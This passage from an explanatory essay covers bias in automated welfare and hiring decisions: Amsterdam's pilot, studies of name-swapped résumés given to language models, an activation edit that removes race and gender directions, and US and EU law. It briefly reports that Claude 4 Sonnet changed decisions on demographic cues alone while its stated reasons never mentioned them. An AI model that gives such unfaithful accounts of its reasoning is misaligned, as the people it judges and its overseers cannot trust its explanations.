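Amsterdam is weak evidence that prejudiced builders or a lack of consultation are to blame, because the team looked for bias, listened to critics and published its results. The choices still open to criticism were the city's. It chose the measure of fairness, the groups to correct for, and the system's purpose, which was to catch errors. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. He had also warned that balancing the data by nationality could put migrant women at a disadvantage, which testing one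 attribute at a time would miss.

Bias also remained after the pilot ended, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said going back to them was also a decision. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

### Anti-bias instructions for language models

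An employer who screens applicants with a commercial language model can't reweight the model's training data or follow the advice to intervene in pre-training. The easiest repair is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that their tests were too simple.

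The researchers gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the names, so that the same applicant appeared to be Black or white, male or female. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple version of the test, bias nearly disappeared. Then they added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

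The bias came back even though the anti-bias instructions were the same. Adding a description of Meta's culture to the prompt widened the racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when they had to select only the top candidates.

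Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks removed the language praising diversity from Meta's page, but the gap stayed about the same. This rules out that language as the cause but doesn't identify the real one, though post-training is again a plausible candidate.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

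### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender from the model's internal activity. At each layer of the network, that activity is a long list of numbers, **v**. They ran a set of artificial examples through the model, averaged the activity for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, **u**, that separates the groups. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced **v** with

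**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**.

The part in brackets is how far the activity lies from the midpoint, *b*. Suppose white-coded names have an average value of 3 along the race direction and Black-coded names an average of 1, so *b* is 2. Résumés with values of 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to 2. Activity at right angles to that direction stays the same.

The gaps fell to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Models had favoured applicants with links to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. The race direction came from separate examples with explicit signals, so this result is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

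This repair is more informative than the instruction because it shows that the models' decisions depended on an internal representation of race or gender. Brown and colleagues asked whether the same was true of X-ray models. The repair doesn't show whether the preference attached to the race or gender representation came from the corpus or from post-training, because the edit would work in either case.

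The repair lowered the share of correct answers on a general knowledge test by a negligible 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, but by 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models and not on the commercial ones, because it requires access to a model's internals. They covered only two races and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions, so even their realistic setting was simpler than real hiring.

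### Evidence from 2026

Later work has done more to support the finding about instructions than to test the internal edit. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, although the gap shrank by about a quarter for GPT-4o and a fifth for Gemini.

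Removing the name eliminated nearly all the advantage. But GPT-4o's safety filter then blocked 42% of the requests, apparently because of the marker that replaced the name. A résumé can still reveal a person's group without a name, as the test with colleges showed.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) suggest in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that developers themselves have changed the bias. They gave 14 models pairs of applications, identical except for a Black-coded or white-coded name, for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, close to the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or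 gender.

This is consistent with models first copying employers' bias, developers then overcorrecting, and later methods coming closer to neutral. But the evidence for that sequence relies on a single model from 2023, and the companies changed their training data as well as their post-training. The prompts were also bare, with no mention of company culture or a quota, so a model that looked neutral here could still fail Karvonen and Marks's harder test.

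Another doubt about internal edits comes from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which describes attempts to switch the gender represented inside Llama 2, an older open model. A standard method, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity, changed the model's preferred words 93% of the time. Yet a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender with 99% accuracy, up from 78% before the change. The paper's own method lowered this to 63%, but also lowered accuracy about people's professions by 6.7 points. These edits differ from the one used on résumés, but they show that changing a model's output doesn't prove that the information is gone, and it could still affect decisions that nobody tested.

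### Liability for effects in the United States

Courts usually have to assign responsibility without experiments like these. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, they can do so without deciding which explanation is right, because liability depends on a practice's effects rather than on intent. An employer without a sufficient business reason for the practice can be liable whether the cause was old records, a careless engineer or a shortcut the model learned. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, according to JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*.

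The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, which Kim and Eisler discuss, blame both data and builders. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 allege that the company's software works with employers' biases and flawed training data (Midpage, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). Because Workday was not the employer, they argue that it acted as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

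More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer configures them, and there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

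One of Workday's arguments resembles a repair test. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the software caused the rejections, one might expect a difference. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would consist of rejections even if the software were badly biased. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at the same employer with the feature on and off. That would be difficult here because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include age.

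The federal government is meanwhile withdrawing from such cases. In its June 2026 enforcement plan, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gives priority to intentional discrimination and promises to "eliminate" disparate-impact theories from its investigations as far as it can, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Federal investigators will then mainly pursue deliberate discrimination by a system's builders, which Barocas and Selbst expected to be much rarer than the unintentional kind.

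The Justice Department wants to narrow the doctrine itself. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, it argued that plaintiffs should have to identify an alternative practice that would still meet the employer's goals, according to Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies*. Researchers could have done this for the health-cost algorithm, because they had the records and could train a model on another label. It would be much harder for an applicant who can't retrain the vendor's model.

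The law has not changed, so applicants and states can still sue, as the National Law Review points out. Some states have gone further. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers can't defend against a discrimination complaint by blaming an automated tool, though evidence of anti-bias testing may help them, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*.

A duty to test achieves little if nobody enforces it. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

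### European duties and the American order on ideology

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that correspond roughly to the separate causes. For uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment and decisions about public benefits, providers must check that their data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for possible biases. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the role the system played.

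These duties have yet to be tested in practice. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amsterdam's experience suggests that the duties may not be enough. The city examined its data, used a readable model and left final decisions to people, but the pilot still went wrong. The city protected applicants by measuring the model's results in use and being willing to stop the pilot.

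President Trump's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases addresses political slant and assumes that it comes from the builders. Agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a description that matches Google's Gemini. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these standards into contracts and to request documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

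An order against intentional slant fits a case like xAI's instructions to Grok, where somebody wrote the offending lines. It fits less well with the left-wing lean that rival companies' models share, which may come from training on similar web pages or from unintended side effects of post-training. A vendor could provide honest documents about such a model even though the model is slanted. To detect the slant, an agency would have to decide what neutral answers look like and then test the model's answers.

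### Excuses and responsibility

Charles Isbell and others objected in the PULSE dispute that blaming the data excuses designers. Opacity can be a second excuse, because nobody has to explain a refusal if the model's reasons can't be known. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that Smart Check would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". Vendors and employers can also shift responsibility to each other when the model isn't opaque. Workday, the vendor, says in its defence that employers make the decisions, and an employer can reply that it relied on Workday's ranking.

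Both excuses make the mistake Stinson described: they confuse where a bias is with who is responsible for it. Responsibility also depends on who could have found and reduced the bias. A manufacturer could have compared patients' illnesses at equal risk scores before outsiders did, even though it didn't create the inequality in American health care. "Nobody can know why" is an even weaker excuse, because Karvonen and Marks found a bias by swapping names, even though they didn't know where the bias came from. A company that can't explain a gap can still measure it, warn its customers or withdraw the product.

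Blaming individuals can let the institution carry on as before. After users found an instruction protecting Musk and Trump from criticism, xAI blamed one employee, but someone changed the prompt again three months later. Replacing Amsterdam's data scientists would have left the city with the same records, the same goal and the same biased caseworkers. The whole Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. This held an institution responsible without blaming a single programmer, though a resignation doesn't repair an algorithm either.

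Rules about blame also affect who looks for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model. Amsterdam tested its model, shared the results and was criticized. If only people who knew about a bias can be at fault, builders are safest not checking. The National Law Review notes that American officials now treat statistics once used to show disparate impact as possible evidence of intent, which could make employers even more reluctant to collect them. Connecticut's rule creates better incentives because employers are responsible for the outcome whether or not they knew about the bias, and having looked for it can help their defense.
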